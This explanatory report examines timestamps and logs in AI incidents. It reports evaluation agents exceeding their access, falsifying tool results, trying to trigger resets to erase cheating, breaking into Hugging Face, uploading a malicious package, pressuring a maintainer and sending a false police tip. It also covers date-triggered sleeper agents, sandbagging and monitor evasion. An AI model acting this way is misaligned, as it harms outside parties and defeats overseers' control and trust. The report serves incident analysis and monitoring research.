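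OpenAI dates the first message on the board to 16:01 on 8 July, whereas METR says that an agent set up the main board at about 23:00. The seven-hour difference probably comes from different definitions of a message rather than a clock error, so better timestamps would not resolve it. According to METR, the agent discovered that it could create directories in the repository, made some as tests, and left its first message for other agents seven hours later. OpenAI probably counted the first test directory as a message.

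Investigators can establish some of the order of events without timestamps. On 11 July, one agent found a way to make Hugging Face's server reveal data. A second agent reproduced it and posted the result on the board, and a third read about it, switched to the attack and posted an alert. Each later agent was responding to what an earlier one had done, so the events must have happened in this order.

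Establishing which agent did something first is much harder when the agents worked separately. At least three agents seem to have falsified a tool result before the agent whose method later spread across the board. METR didn't know why the others' methods had not spread, but it considered the possibility that its timestamps were wrong and the three had not been earlier.

The error bounds of two agents' estimates add up, so if each bound is five minutes, the estimates must be more than ten minutes apart to establish which event came first. In stretches like those METR tested, one or both estimates would be off by more than five minutes in up to 0.4% of comparisons. This would happen more often where anchors are sparse.

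One falsification appeared to predate the main board. METR thinks this is a mistake. The transcript may have been out of order, the estimated time may have been far off, or the event may not have been a falsification.

Searches for the earliest event are especially likely to turn up mistakes of this kind. If a few of many estimated times are hours too early, those events will be listed ahead of the one that really came first. The median error of 12 seconds is therefore weak evidence that the event at the top of the list belongs there.

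Short durations are uncertain too. One of the three early transcripts ends an estimated 22 seconds after the agent falsified a result, and METR infers that the agent probably crashed its own run. The estimate could easily be off by more than 22 seconds, especially near the end of a transcript. The inference is still reasonable if very few messages followed the falsification, because counting messages doesn't depend on the clock.

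The board is better evidence for small differences in time, because the same repository stored all the entries. On 13 July, two agents posted message-signing keys at 07:54:18.501 and 07:54:19.718. If both times came from one clock, the order of the posts is probably right even if that clock was several minutes off. But the times don't show which agent first decided to post a key.

Agents often included what appears to be the time of day in their messages. One agent created a mailbox on the board at 21:13 on 9 July, and its announcement contained the code "OS2113". If such codes are times, an examiner could use them to compare the agents' clocks with the repository's to about the nearest minute.

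### Container resets and missing stretches

Each agent worked in a *container*, an isolated software environment on a shared machine. Some containers crashed and returned to an earlier state, which erased the agent's recent activity from its transcript and memory, but its messages stayed on the board. Two of the 100 messages METR sampled came from an erased period, both from the same agent. The agent later saw them and noted in its reasoning that it didn't remember sending them.

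METR estimates that resets erased about 3 to 4% of what the agents did after they found the board. An unknown share of the transcripts also end before the agents stopped. In total, METR believes it had records of a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

The losses were uneven because the resets came in waves, with one late on 9 July and two larger ones late on 10 July and early on 11 July. The average may therefore be well below the share missing from the night before the attack grew.

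A reset can also distort the estimated times of the remaining messages. Suppose an agent produces a message every 30 seconds, starting with message 200 at 10:00. At 11:00, a reset returns it to its state at 10:30, when it had reached message 260. The transcript loses everything from the half hour before the reset, and the agent continues from 11:00 with a new message 261. It reaches message 320 at 11:30.

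If there are anchors only at messages 200 and 320, the method sees 120 steps in 90 minutes, or 45 seconds each:

| Message | True time | Estimated time |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 10:00:00 | 10:00:00 |
| 260 | 10:30:00 | 10:45:00 |
| 261 | 11:00:30 | 10:45:45 |
| 320 | 11:30:00 | 11:30:00 |

The estimates are wrong by about 15 minutes in opposite directions before and after the reset, so the missing half hour doesn't appear in the timeline. METR adjusted its method for resets, but OpenAI had the details removed from the published report, so outsiders can't check the adjustment.

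The agents kept their own record of the resets. They had been told to attack a piece of software and hoped to use a reset to replace it with an easier version, so they tried to predict when resets would happen. One agent set up a program that posted to the board at regular intervals. When its container crashed, the posts stopped, which showed the time of the crash to within one interval. METR counted about 1,500 automated entries from programs that tracked resets. These entries are useful to an examiner because a reset could not erase them.

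Resets also make it harder to show that something did not happen. Some agents tried to cause a reset to remove evidence of cheating from their transcripts. METR found no case where this worked, but a successful attempt could have erased the evidence that it happened. METR is fairly confident that none succeeded before 14 July, mainly because the messages on the board describe a long series of failures.

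There is a larger gap before the attack. OpenAI replaced the repository on 6 July after agents broke into it, and the new one did not contain the earlier messages. OpenAI says it preserved the old repository's storage, but METR saw only one transcript from before the replacement.

### Hugging Face's timeline

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company reconstructed its side of the attack by using AI models to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events, which took hours instead of the usual days. The company first tried commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the attack commands in the log. It then used GLM-5.2, which it could run on its own computers.

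Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) followed on 27 July. It has an animated companion, Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a frontier-lab agent intrusion*, which replays 17,613 actions in about 6,280 groups. The daily figures come from noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*:

| Date | Actions | Share | Main activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 July | 3,779 | 21% | Taking over the outside sandbox |
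| 10 July | 1,135 | 6% | Reconnaissance |
| 11 July | 7,677 | 44% | Spreading through Hugging Face's systems |
| 12 July | 3,892 | 22% | Internal network and source code |
| 13 July | 1,130 | 6% | Copying data out and cleaning up |

Messages on the agents' board also peaked on 11 July, according to METR. Hugging Face's log and the board came from different companies' systems, so the matching peaks are good evidence that most of the activity took place that day. They don't show the order of events a few minutes apart.

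The number of actions in a day is a poor guide to how important that day was. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the roughly 17,600 actions failed. The count for 10 July was among the lowest, even though an agent posted the Hugging Face credentials that day. Some actions may also have changed nothing. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's timeline, said that whenever the agent sent a destructive command to a cloud service, it asked the service only to simulate the result.

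Hugging Face and OpenAI give different starting times for the attack. Hugging Face's replay begins in the outside sandbox at 02:28 on 9 July, while OpenAI dates the first code that agents ran there to 08:30. The replay may include earlier attempts to get in, since OpenAI also reports that agents had shared full instructions for breaking into the sandbox by 03:32. A clock error of six hours is possible too, but the report gives more support to the first explanation.

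Credentials and other shared details connected the two companies' investigations. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials because of the attack. It had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's repository in its own investigation. These details were much stronger evidence of a connection than matching times would have been, because unrelated events can easily happen at the same time.

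## Behaviour that is delayed or depends on the date

Even an accurate timeline of an agent's actions may not show when their effects will occur, or whether the agent would have acted differently if it had treated another date as current. A model may also *sandbag*, which means deliberately performing below its ability on a test, and this can happen with or without any dependence on the date.

| Behaviour | Invented example | Evidence for it | Ordinary explanations to rule out |
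|---|---|---|---|
| Delayed effect | In May, an agent schedules a job that deletes a backup in August | The command contains the delay, and a record links it to the deletion | A slow network or a long queue |
| Date-dependent conduct | A model writes safe code when its prompt gives the year as 2026 and unsafe code when it gives 2027 | The conduct changes over many runs when only the stated date changes | Chance, or a new version of the model or its tools |
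| Sandbagging | A model fails a safety test that it could pass | The model has shown the ability elsewhere, and its reasoning shows that it chose to fail | Lack of ability, a broken tool or a time limit |

### Effects that outlast the transcript

METR sampled 100 messages from the July 2026 message board. Three of them appeared after the transcript of the agent that had probably written them ended, with gaps of 30 minutes, two hours and about 3.5 hours. The message with the longest gap was posted automatically by a background process that the agent had left running. METR found the tool call that had started this process many hours before the message appeared.

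METR thinks that the agent was probably still working and that the end of its transcript is missing, because the process could run only while the agent's container was running. The container may also have kept running after the agent finished. Either way, someone who read only the transcript would miss the message.

Other agents set up programs that sent information about the scoring system back to the board after the agents had submitted their tasks and stopped running.

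Logging has to continue after an agent stops, until someone has shut down its container and cancelled any jobs it scheduled elsewhere. Operators also have to keep older logs long enough to trace a delayed action back to when it was scheduled. Suppose an agent schedules a job on 12 May that deletes a backup on 12 August, and someone notices the loss on 1 September. An operator that keeps logs for 90 days will have erased the 12 May record on 10 August, two days before the deletion. It needed to keep that record for at least 112 days, which is 92 until the deletion and 20 more until someone noticed.

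Matching times does little to connect a delayed effect to its cause, because a scheduled job may carry out a deletion three months after the agent that scheduled it has finished. An identifier that appears in both records, such as the job's number, is a better link. The call that started a process also "happened before", in Lamport's sense, everything the process does. The sandbox log that Dai and colleagues used records every process as it starts, but it would not cover a job that runs on an outside service.

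Such records also help to distinguish a planned delay from slowness. If an email leaves at 14:03 and arrives at 17:30, the mail server's log may show that the server spent the time retrying a failed delivery. If the agent's command was to hold the email until 17:30, the delay was planned. A planned delay alone is not a sign of misconduct, because people and programs often schedule harmless jobs.

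### How a model learns the date

A language model has no internal clock. It can get the date from its prompt, a tool, or dated files and web pages. Without these, it can only estimate the date from its training data.

*Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) used two tests to find out which year models assume. One gave a model the start of a sentence that mentioned a year and checked whether it continued in the past tense or in the present or future. The other asked directly for the current year. For models that had been through the final stages of training, both tests gave a year within one year of the end of the training data. A model whose data end in 2023 may therefore still assume in 2026 that the year is about 2023.

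When the prompt stated a different year, the models' direct answer about the year changed to match it in 94.6% of cases, but the year implied by their verb tense matched in only 1.7%. Telling a model that it is 2028 changes its answer about the date, but not everything in the model that depends on it. The models tested were small by current standards, so leading models may behave differently.

Recent agents often look up the date when they need it. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (2026) tested this by resuming conversations after a gap without giving the date. Four models with visible reasoning called a clock tool in 157 of 168 replies (93.5%). A fifth, Qwen3-VL-Plus, called it once in 42 turns. Even when given the dates, it classified only 1 of 14 past dates correctly. *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2025) had reported that agents failed to allow for the time between turns when deciding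 whether to use a tool. Agents may have improved since then, but the two studies used different tests.

Models have been much worse at judging how long their own work takes. Garikaparthi (2026), in *Can LLMs Perceive Time?*, asked four models to estimate their completion times for 68 tasks. GPT-5's estimates were typically 6.1 times the true duration and GPT-4o's 3.6 times, while two small open models typically underestimated. The models' estimates were little better after they had finished the tasks. GPT-4o reported 42 seconds for tasks that had taken eight, and 30 seconds for agent tasks that had run for ten minutes.

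GPT-5 and GPT-4o are no longer leading models, but Garikaparthi's explanation probably still holds for any model without a clock tool: the model receives text, not elapsed time, and its speed depends on hardware it can't observe. To find out how long an agent worked, an auditor should use the harness's monotonic clock, not the agent's account.

### Models trained to change with the year

A model doesn't need a sense of elapsed time to behave differently in different years, because it can respond to a year given in its prompt. Evan Hubinger and colleagues demonstrated this in "Sleeper Agents" (January 2024), a paper described in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024). They trained a model to write good code when the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when it was 2024. They then gave it standard safety training with the year still set to 2023. When they changed the year to 2024,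 the model still inserted the flaws.

The researchers also trained some of the models to write out their reasoning, including the inference that they were still in training because the year was 2023. Editing this reasoning changed what the models did next. *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that training aimed at removing the unsafe behaviour sometimes taught the models to recognise their cue more precisely, which hid the behaviour better.

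The experiment showed that safety training does not automatically carry over from one date to another when a model already follows a different rule for the second date. An obvious objection is that the training could hardly have worked, because the model already behaved well in 2023 and more examples from 2023 gave it no reason to change what it did in 2024. Astral Codex Ten replies that developers rely on training to carry over to cases it did not include. A model that learns on a Wednesday not to write racist text, for example, also avoids it on a Thursday.

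In 2025, Vivek Hebbar proposed that developers frequently retrain their models on recent tasks. In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) tested whether this would solve the problem. They built a small model that could follow any of three rules. Each rule was to answer questions dated up to a certain year (2024, 2025 or 2026) and refuse later ones. The questions were the same for every year except for the date label. The researchers then rewarded correct answers to questions labelled 2025, and afterwards to questions labelled 2026.

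| Stage | Most common rule | Share of responses that followed it | Accuracy on 2027 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the updates | Refuse after 2024 | 78% | 0% |
| After training on 2025 | Refuse after 2025 | 81% | 0% |
| After training on 2026 | Refuse after 2026 | 96% | 0% |

The first update did not make the model follow the broadest rule, although that rule would also have earned the full reward. For a simplified version of the training, Barzdukas and colleagues prove that when two rules earn the same reward, the one more common at the start gains ground on the other. The result is consistent with this proof, since 15% of the examples in the initial training data followed the 2025 rule and only 5% followed the 2026 rule.

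All three rules refused questions from 2027, so training had no better rule to select, which makes the 0% for that year less surprising. Barzdukas and colleagues present their models as artificial demonstrations that such a failure is possible, and do not claim to show how often it happens.

In both experiments, researchers trained the models to behave differently depending on the date. None of the studies discussed here reports a model that developed date-dependent misconduct without such training. Hubinger accepts that a model might never acquire such deceptive behaviour on its own, but argues that this would be the only protection, because the usual safety training would not remove the behaviour once a model had it.

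### From a test on one date to conduct on another

Developers test a model before release and use the results to predict how it will behave afterwards. The inference has three steps:

1. The model behaved well in tests up to today.
2. Its conduct does not depend on the date, or on anything else that will have changed by next year.
3. It will therefore behave well next year.

The tests support only the first step. The second is usually left unstated, and no number of tests under today's date can establish it.

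Astral Codex Ten credits the computer scientist Scott Aaronson with comparing this to a puzzle in philosophy. In the puzzle, "grue" means green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every observation of grass so far fits "grass is grue" as well as it fits "grass is green". People prefer "green" because it is the simpler rule, and AI models also seem to tend towards simpler rules. This is a fairly good reason to accept the second step for most models, but a weaker one if someone may have tampered with the training data, because they could have taught the model the more complicated rule.

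Testers can check the second step directly by changing the date in the prompt. In both experiments, this revealed the behaviour. However, a prompt with a false date is not the same as a test on that date. Van Adrichem and colleagues found that the year implied by a model's verb tenses hardly changes. Any websites the agent visits will also still show the true date.

A difference in behaviour between two dates may also be due to chance. Suppose a model writes unsafe code in 3 of 100 runs dated 2026 and in 18 of 100 runs dated 2027. If the date made no difference, a gap this large would occur in fewer than one in a thousand such comparisons. The date is then the likely cause if the testers kept everything else the same, including the model's version, the tasks and the tools.

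To make this comparison, an auditor needs a record of both the date the model was given and the true date of each run. The two may differ by accident, for example when an agent looks up the time on a virtual machine restored from an old snapshot.

Barzdukas and colleagues also suggest putting as little date information as possible into prompts if such failures turn out to be reasonably likely. This may do little for agents with a clock tool, because most of the agents in *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* looked up the date when the prompt omitted it.

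### How well testers detect sandbagging

Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, tested the detection of sandbagging with a contest between two teams. The first team prepared five models and trained two of them to underperform on certain tests. It gave some of the models odd habits, such as overusing double negatives, to mislead the second team. The second team had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models without training any of the models, and then another 80 in which it could train them.

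| Model | Truth | Testers' probability of sandbagging, first phase | Second phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baobab | Not sandbagging | 92% | 92% |
| Maple | Not sandbagging | 91% | 49% |
| Yew | Not sandbagging | 95% | 95% |
| Cedar | Sandbagging | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagging | 93% | 49% |

The testers classified one of the five models correctly in the first phase and two in the second. In the first phase, they concluded that only Cedar should be deployed. Cedar imitated a weaker model, so its mistakes looked unintentional.

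The most effective method was to train a model on one correct answer from the test. This restored both sandbagging models to full performance. However, the testers ran out of time to try it on the task where Oak underperformed, and the researchers confirmed the result for that task only afterwards. The same training sometimes raised the other models' scores too, so it is better at removing underperformance than at showing that the underperformance was deliberate.

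Taylor and colleagues caution that they studied only one team of testers and ten models, five of them from a practice round, so the results do not give a reliable detection rate. Models that sandbag without having been trained to might be easier or harder to detect than models trained to do it.

Other methods have clear weaknesses:

- **Scores below chance.** Someone who guesses on a test with four options per question should get about 25 of 100 right. A score of 10 would be very unlikely by chance, and suggests that the person knew the answers and avoided them. But when researchers told small models to underperform, the models tended to favour certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers (*Below-Chance Blindness*, 2026).
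- **Asking the model.** In *Did you lie?* (2026), researchers put 11 questions about sandbagging to ordinary models. One Llama model falsely answered yes to three of them and a smaller one to six, though three other ordinary models made no such errors.
- **Reading the model's internal activity.** According to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026), the accuracy of this method varies between models, and a detector for one type of deception often fails on another.

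Whether models sandbag without being told to depends partly on what counts as being told. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stated in late 2025 that models could sometimes sandbag when prompted, but that there was no evidence yet that they did so spontaneously. *Below-Chance Blindness* cites 2024 research as showing spontaneous scheming, including strategic underperformance. Taylor and colleagues cite the same research, but note that its scenarios were specially constructed.

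### What reliable dates add

Reliable dates help testers make fair comparisons. Suppose a model solves a task in nine of ten runs in March and in one of ten runs in May. If dated records show that the model's version did not change in between, a lack of ability is unlikely to explain the drop. But if the developer retrained the model in April, the training may have damaged the ability.

Records of how long runs take can reveal failures caused by slowness. Taylor and colleagues left one task out of the contest for two models because runs often reached the time limit, and results differed significantly between faster and slower machines. A tester who saw only the scores might have mistaken low scores caused by a slow machine for sandbagging.

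Dated scores can't show whether a model failed on purpose, because a search tool that broke in May could produce exactly the same scores as a model that chose to fail. *Propensities Please* (2026) therefore counted an answer as sandbagged only if it was wrong and an AI judge, after reading the full transcript, found that the model had submitted it deliberately. This method works when the model's reasoning shows the decision. It would not have worked on Cedar or Oak, because their training let them underperform without first reasoning about it.

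## Measuring how quickly a monitor detects misconduct

An accurate monitor may still be of little use if it recognises misconduct only after the harm is done. *Detection delay* is the time from the start of misconduct to the alert. To measure it, an auditor needs reliable times for both events and has to decide what counts as the start.

The alert is also only one of several moments that matter. In this invented case, an agent copies customer records to an outside website:

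| Moment | Time |
|---|---|
| Misconduct starts: the agent copies the first record | 14:00 |
| Evidence becomes visible: the harness sends its log to the monitor | 14:10 |
| The monitor alerts | 14:12 |
| An engineer reads the alert | 14:40 |
| The activity stops: the engineer shuts the agent down | 14:55 |

The monitor's developer could truthfully report a time of two minutes, measured from the arrival of the evidence to the alert. But the detection delay was 12 minutes, and the agent was copying records for 55 minutes. A better monitor could save at most two of those 55 minutes. Faster delivery of the log could save ten, and an engineer who read alerts immediately could save 28.

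How early evidence becomes visible depends on what the monitor examines. A monitor that reads an agent's reasoning may find a plan to exfiltrate data before the agent acts on it, whereas one that watches network traffic cannot detect the exfiltration until data leave the machine.

The five moments can also come in a different order. An agent may finish its misconduct hours before anyone gets an alert. By contrast, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a program that checks the actions of Claude models during tests. If a model tries to escape its test environment, the program blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person.

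### An alert that may have come before the action

Suppose an agent deleted a file at 14:02, give or take five minutes, and a monitor with an accurate clock alerted at 14:05. An uncertainty of this size is realistic if the time of the deletion is an estimate, like METR's for the July transcripts. The deletion happened between 13:57 and 14:07, so the delay was between

14:05 − 14:07 = −2 minutes

and

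14:05 − 13:57 = 8 minutes.

A negative delay would mean that the alert came before the deletion and was about something else. An auditor can't rule this out from the times alone. But if the alert includes the result of the deletion, the deletion must have come first, and the delay was between 0 and 8 minutes.

In that case, the times are good enough to show that the monitor met a 30-minute target, but not that it met a five-minute one.

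As with NTP measurements, averaging doesn't remove a constant error. If the harness's clock is always three minutes slow and the monitor's is correct, every measured delay is three minutes too long.

### Incidents that the monitor misses

Suppose a test contains ten incidents. The monitor detects six of them, after 1, 2, 4, 4, 9 and 30 minutes, and misses the other four. The median delay among the six is 4 minutes. To include the four missed incidents, the tester can treat their delays as longer than 30 minutes. The fifth and sixth shortest delays are then 9 and 30 minutes, so the median for all ten is 19.5 minutes.

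Leaving missed incidents out of the median delay can make a worse monitor look faster. If one monitor detects six of ten incidents, after 1, 2, 4, 4, 9 and 30 minutes, its median delay is 4 minutes. If a second monitor detects only the four that took 4 minutes or less, with the same delays, its median is 3 minutes. It is fairer to compare the share of all incidents that each monitor detects within a set time. Within ten minutes, the first monitor detects five of the ten and the second detects four.

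The testers know about the missed incidents only because they planted them, and in ordinary use nobody knows how many incidents a monitor has missed. In July 2026, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems during security tests. That search had missed some transcripts, and in August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them for Claude to review, and Anthropic reported that the review found no other cases as severe.

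A calculation of Anthropic's typical detection delay at the end of July would therefore have left out an incident that took between six and eight months to find. After an incident in its own tests, the UK AI Security Institute also scanned about 40,000 past transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

### Testing a monitor on stored transcripts

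Testers don't have to wait for a new incident to measure delay. They can run a monitor on the transcript of an old one, in what is effectively a replay for the monitor, since the agent doesn't run again. To get a realistic delay, they have to show the monitor only what existed at each moment:

1. They give the monitor the record as it stood after the first step, then after the second, and so on.
2. They note the first step at which it alerts.
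3. They find out when that step's record would have reached the monitor, and add the time the monitor needs to process it.
4. They subtract the time at which the misconduct started.

Suppose an agent copies a password at 14:00 (step 20), uses it at 14:20 (step 41), and writes at 14:45 (step 58) that it had no permission to do so. A monitor that receives the whole transcript flags the run and cites step 20. If the monitor detected the theft only because of the admission in step 58, it would not have alerted before 14:45, though a tester might conclude from the cited step that it would have alerted at 14:00.

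Later information can get into the test in less obvious ways. If the harness sent its log in batches, the line for step 20 may not have reached the monitor until 14:15, so the tester needs the arrival time as well as the event time. Developers may have improved the monitor after studying the same incident. The monitor may even have seen the transcript in training. This is a real possibility for one of the Anthropic incidents, because the company has published that transcript in full. But a stored transcript may also lack evidence that a live monitor would have had, such as the activity that container resets erased in July.

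A short detection delay means little unless the false alarm rate is also known, because a monitor that alerts at the first step of every run has no delay. Checking after each step also creates many opportunities for false alarms. If a monitor wrongly alerts at one step in 1,000, and its errors are independent, it will raise at least one false alarm in about 63% of harmless 1,000-step runs.

Anthropic ran several monitors on the transcripts of its incidents. Its new live monitors, which can block an action, caught the behaviour reliably. The filters that normally accompany its Claude Fable 5 model would have blocked all three of the main incidents, and those in its coding product would have blocked two. A new monitor that reads transcripts afterwards, including the model's reasoning, would have missed the most worrying incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public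 software repository. The model repeatedly stated in its reasoning that its environment was simulated, so the monitor classed the harm as not real.

This is useful evidence about what the monitors can catch, but not about how early they catch it. Each run contained roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a monitor would count as successful whether it alerted in the first hour or the last.

### Dates that give the test away

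Testers can also mix artificial transcripts of misconduct with ordinary ones, but the timestamps may reveal which are artificial. For example, if the testers made all the artificial transcripts in one week of May and collected the ordinary ones between January and April, a monitor could get a perfect score by flagging everything dated May.

The intervals between steps can be just as revealing. In some of Anthropic's simulated scenarios, an AI model simulated the tools and made up their results. In such transcripts, a large download may take no longer than reading a short file. If testers insert misconduct into a real transcript, the timestamps may jump or repeat where it was inserted, or a date inside a tool's output may contradict the timestamp on that line.

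Such clues can make the measured delay too short as well as the detection rate too high. A monitor that recognises an artificial transcript from the date on its first line can alert at step 1, even if the misconduct starts at step 20. The step numbers show that this alert came too early. If a monitor often produces such alerts on artificial transcripts but rarely on ordinary ones, this suggests that it is responding to something other than misconduct.

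Xu and Gao exposed a similar shortcut in failure benchmarks with a rule that ignored what had gone wrong. The equivalent test here is a rule that uses only the timestamps. If it can pick out the artificial transcripts, the monitor may also be using timestamps to identify them. Moving all the dates into the same period removes the simplest clue, but the new dates may conflict with those on web pages that the agent read.

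### Delays in real incidents

Companies and institutes publish three kinds of figures about delay: times measured in real incidents, targets, and claims about what a monitor would have done. The figures below come from OpenAI, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* on its tests, and from two news reports about a false tip that a Claude model sent to the police in Philadelphia: Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026).

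| Organisation | From | To | Time | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Alert on 27 June | Staff start stopping the evaluation on 19 July | 22 days | Measured |
| OpenAI | Alert on 19 July | Staff start stopping the evaluation | 5 hours 34 minutes | Measured |
| OpenAI | Concerning activity comes to light | Staff receive a notification | 30 minutes | Target |
| OpenAI | Staff receive a severe alert | They pause the activity, unless they can show that the alert is false | 30 minutes | Target |
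| OpenAI | Alert from a newer monitor | Agents break into Hugging Face | More than a day | Counterfactual |
| UK AI Security Institute | First unsanctioned action, 25 July | Alert on the morning of 28 July | 2 to 3.5 days | Measured, from dates only |
| UK AI Security Institute | Alert | All runs ended | Within an hour | Measured |
| Anthropic | False tip, 18 July | Police learn of it, 7 October | 81 days | Measured |

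### OpenAI's alerts

The alert on 27 June was about agents scanning OpenAI's internal research network. How late it was depends on what counts as the start of the misconduct:

| Possible start, from OpenAI's list of events | Time until the alert |
|---|---|
| 20 April: agents first write a file of their own to the software repository | 68 days |
| 12 May: an agent leaves the first message for other agents there | 46 days |
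| 26 June, 20:15 UTC: agents use a flaw to gain administrator access | About 4 to 28 hours |

Around 26 May, before the tool's June alert, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and getting internet access that it was not supposed to have. After the alert, responders traced the scanning to the ExploitGym evaluation and found that agents were using the repository as a message board. The on-call staff nevertheless advised that there was no need to stop the run. The agents' heavy use of the repository made it crash on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it, and the evaluations resumed on 7 July.

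In early July, the leaders responsible for incident response did not realise how significant the message board was. The main problem in June and early July was therefore the response to the alert rather than a slow monitor. People investigated the alert but did not stop the activity for good. OpenAI concedes in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that some early signals should have led to an earlier response.

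Staff responded much faster on 19 July, when the alert came at 12:03 UTC and they began to stop the runs at 17:37. Between those times, agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying server and created an administrator account.

That alert came seven days and 20 hours after an agent first ran a command on a Hugging Face server. The alert was about unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems, so it would be misleading to call this interval the time OpenAI took to detect the attack.

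### A claim about a monitor that wasn't running

OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning, but they did not cover the evaluations in the incident. OpenAI says that the current version of these monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This claim is plausible because the agents often described their actions openly, but there are several reasons for caution.

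One is that the monitor may have benefited from hindsight. For its investigation, OpenAI improved a monitor's ability to find the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident, but it does not say whether the monitor in the claim had these improvements. If it did, the result shows how well the monitor recognises an attack that OpenAI had already studied, and the monitor might do worse on a new one. OpenAI also gives no false alarm rate with the claim.

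"More than a day before" the break-in is also not a detection delay, because it is measured back from the harm rather than forward from the start of the misconduct. A Hugging Face server first revealed internal data at 04:38 on 11 July, so the claim would be true even if the alert came at 04:30 on 10 July, when the agents had already had internet access for over two days.

The claim also covers only the alert, not the staff's response to it. A day's warning would have been enough if staff had responded as they did on 19 July, but not if they had responded as they did on 27 June.

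The new targets address this later stage. If staff meet both, they will pause a severe case within an hour of its detection. The targets don't limit how long a monitor takes to detect misconduct after it starts. An earlier OpenAI monitor, for coding agents, reviewed interactions within 30 minutes of their completion, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand. If an agent misbehaved in the first hour of a ten-hour session, the review could therefore come more than nine hours later and still meet the 30-minute limit.

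### The UK institute's hour

The UK AI Security Institute stopped its agents much faster than OpenAI did, even though its figure covers the time until every run had ended and OpenAI's covers only the time until staff began stopping the agents. The institute's staff were reviewing the agent's activity within minutes. Their problem was also simpler, because they had 122 runs of one exercise, while OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents.

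The hour does not include the two to three and a half days before the alert. During the test, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the code.

The alert went off when data left a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. The institute had general security monitoring but nothing designed to watch the evaluation as it ran. It is now adding monitoring that can flag or block actions as they happen.

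### Anthropic's false police tip

On 18 July, Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks for random web pages and carry them out. On a Philadelphia police website, the model filled in a form indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder. Anthropic told the police on 7 October. They found the tip in the website's records, labelled as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them.

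The 81 days include both the time Anthropic took to discover the tip and the time it then took to tell the police. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report that the company discovered the tip more than two months after the model sent it. If that second-hand account is right, discovery took most of the 81 days, and Anthropic told the police within 19 days of finding out. The spam label kept the tip from the police throughout, so the delay probably did little harm.

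Anthropic had also taken months to find its earlier security incidents. It disclosed three in July, the first of which dated from April. On 23 July, Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations and began the review that found the incidents. The review was a response to OpenAI's announcement two days earlier, not to an alert from a monitor. Until then, Anthropic had monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran, but had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Misconduct in a run outside the sample can go unnoticed indefinitely.

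## What laws and standards require of clocks and logs

The European Union's AI Act requires certain AI systems to keep logs and certain companies to report serious incidents within days. It doesn't limit how inaccurate a log's clock may be or require a timestamp from anyone outside the company. Trading and electricity regulators do limit clock error, because they have to put events at many organisations in order.

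### The AI Act's logging rules

The Act's logging duties apply only to *high-risk* systems. Some of these are safety components of products, such as medical devices, that are regulated under the laws listed in Annex I. Others serve purposes listed in Annex III, such as remote biometric identification or the administration of justice. An agent that only sends a company's routine emails would probably belong to neither group.

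*Article 12* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) sets out the main rule, which requires a high-risk system to be technically able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The logs must help identify risks and substantial modifications. They must also help the *provider*, which develops the system or markets it under its own name, and the *deployer*, which uses it, monitor how it works.

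Article 12 mentions dates and times only for remote biometric identification, such as comparing the faces of passers-by with a watchlist. Logs from these systems must show when each use started and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result. VDE's *EU AI Act* (2025), a summary by a German technology association, calls this a duty to keep "precise timestamps", but Article 12 doesn't specify how precise they must be, so its wording alone does not rule out a log that rounds times to the nearest minute.

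Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, according to the text on activeMind.legal. Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. Six months would have been enough for the hypothetical backup deletion described earlier, where the operator needed its log for 112 days. It might not have been enough for the January 2026 incident that Anthropic found in August, if these rules had applied to it.

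The logging duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. In July, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for those in Annex I, partly because the supporting standards were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the systems were already on the market. Some high-risk systems may therefore run for years without the logs that Article 12 describes.

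Article 73, the rule on reporting serious incidents, still applies from 2 August 2026, according to the amended timetable in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. However, it covers only high-risk systems, and most of the provisions that define "high-risk" don't apply until later. The rule will therefore probably have little practical effect before December 2027, though this is inferred from the timetable and isn't stated in the Act.

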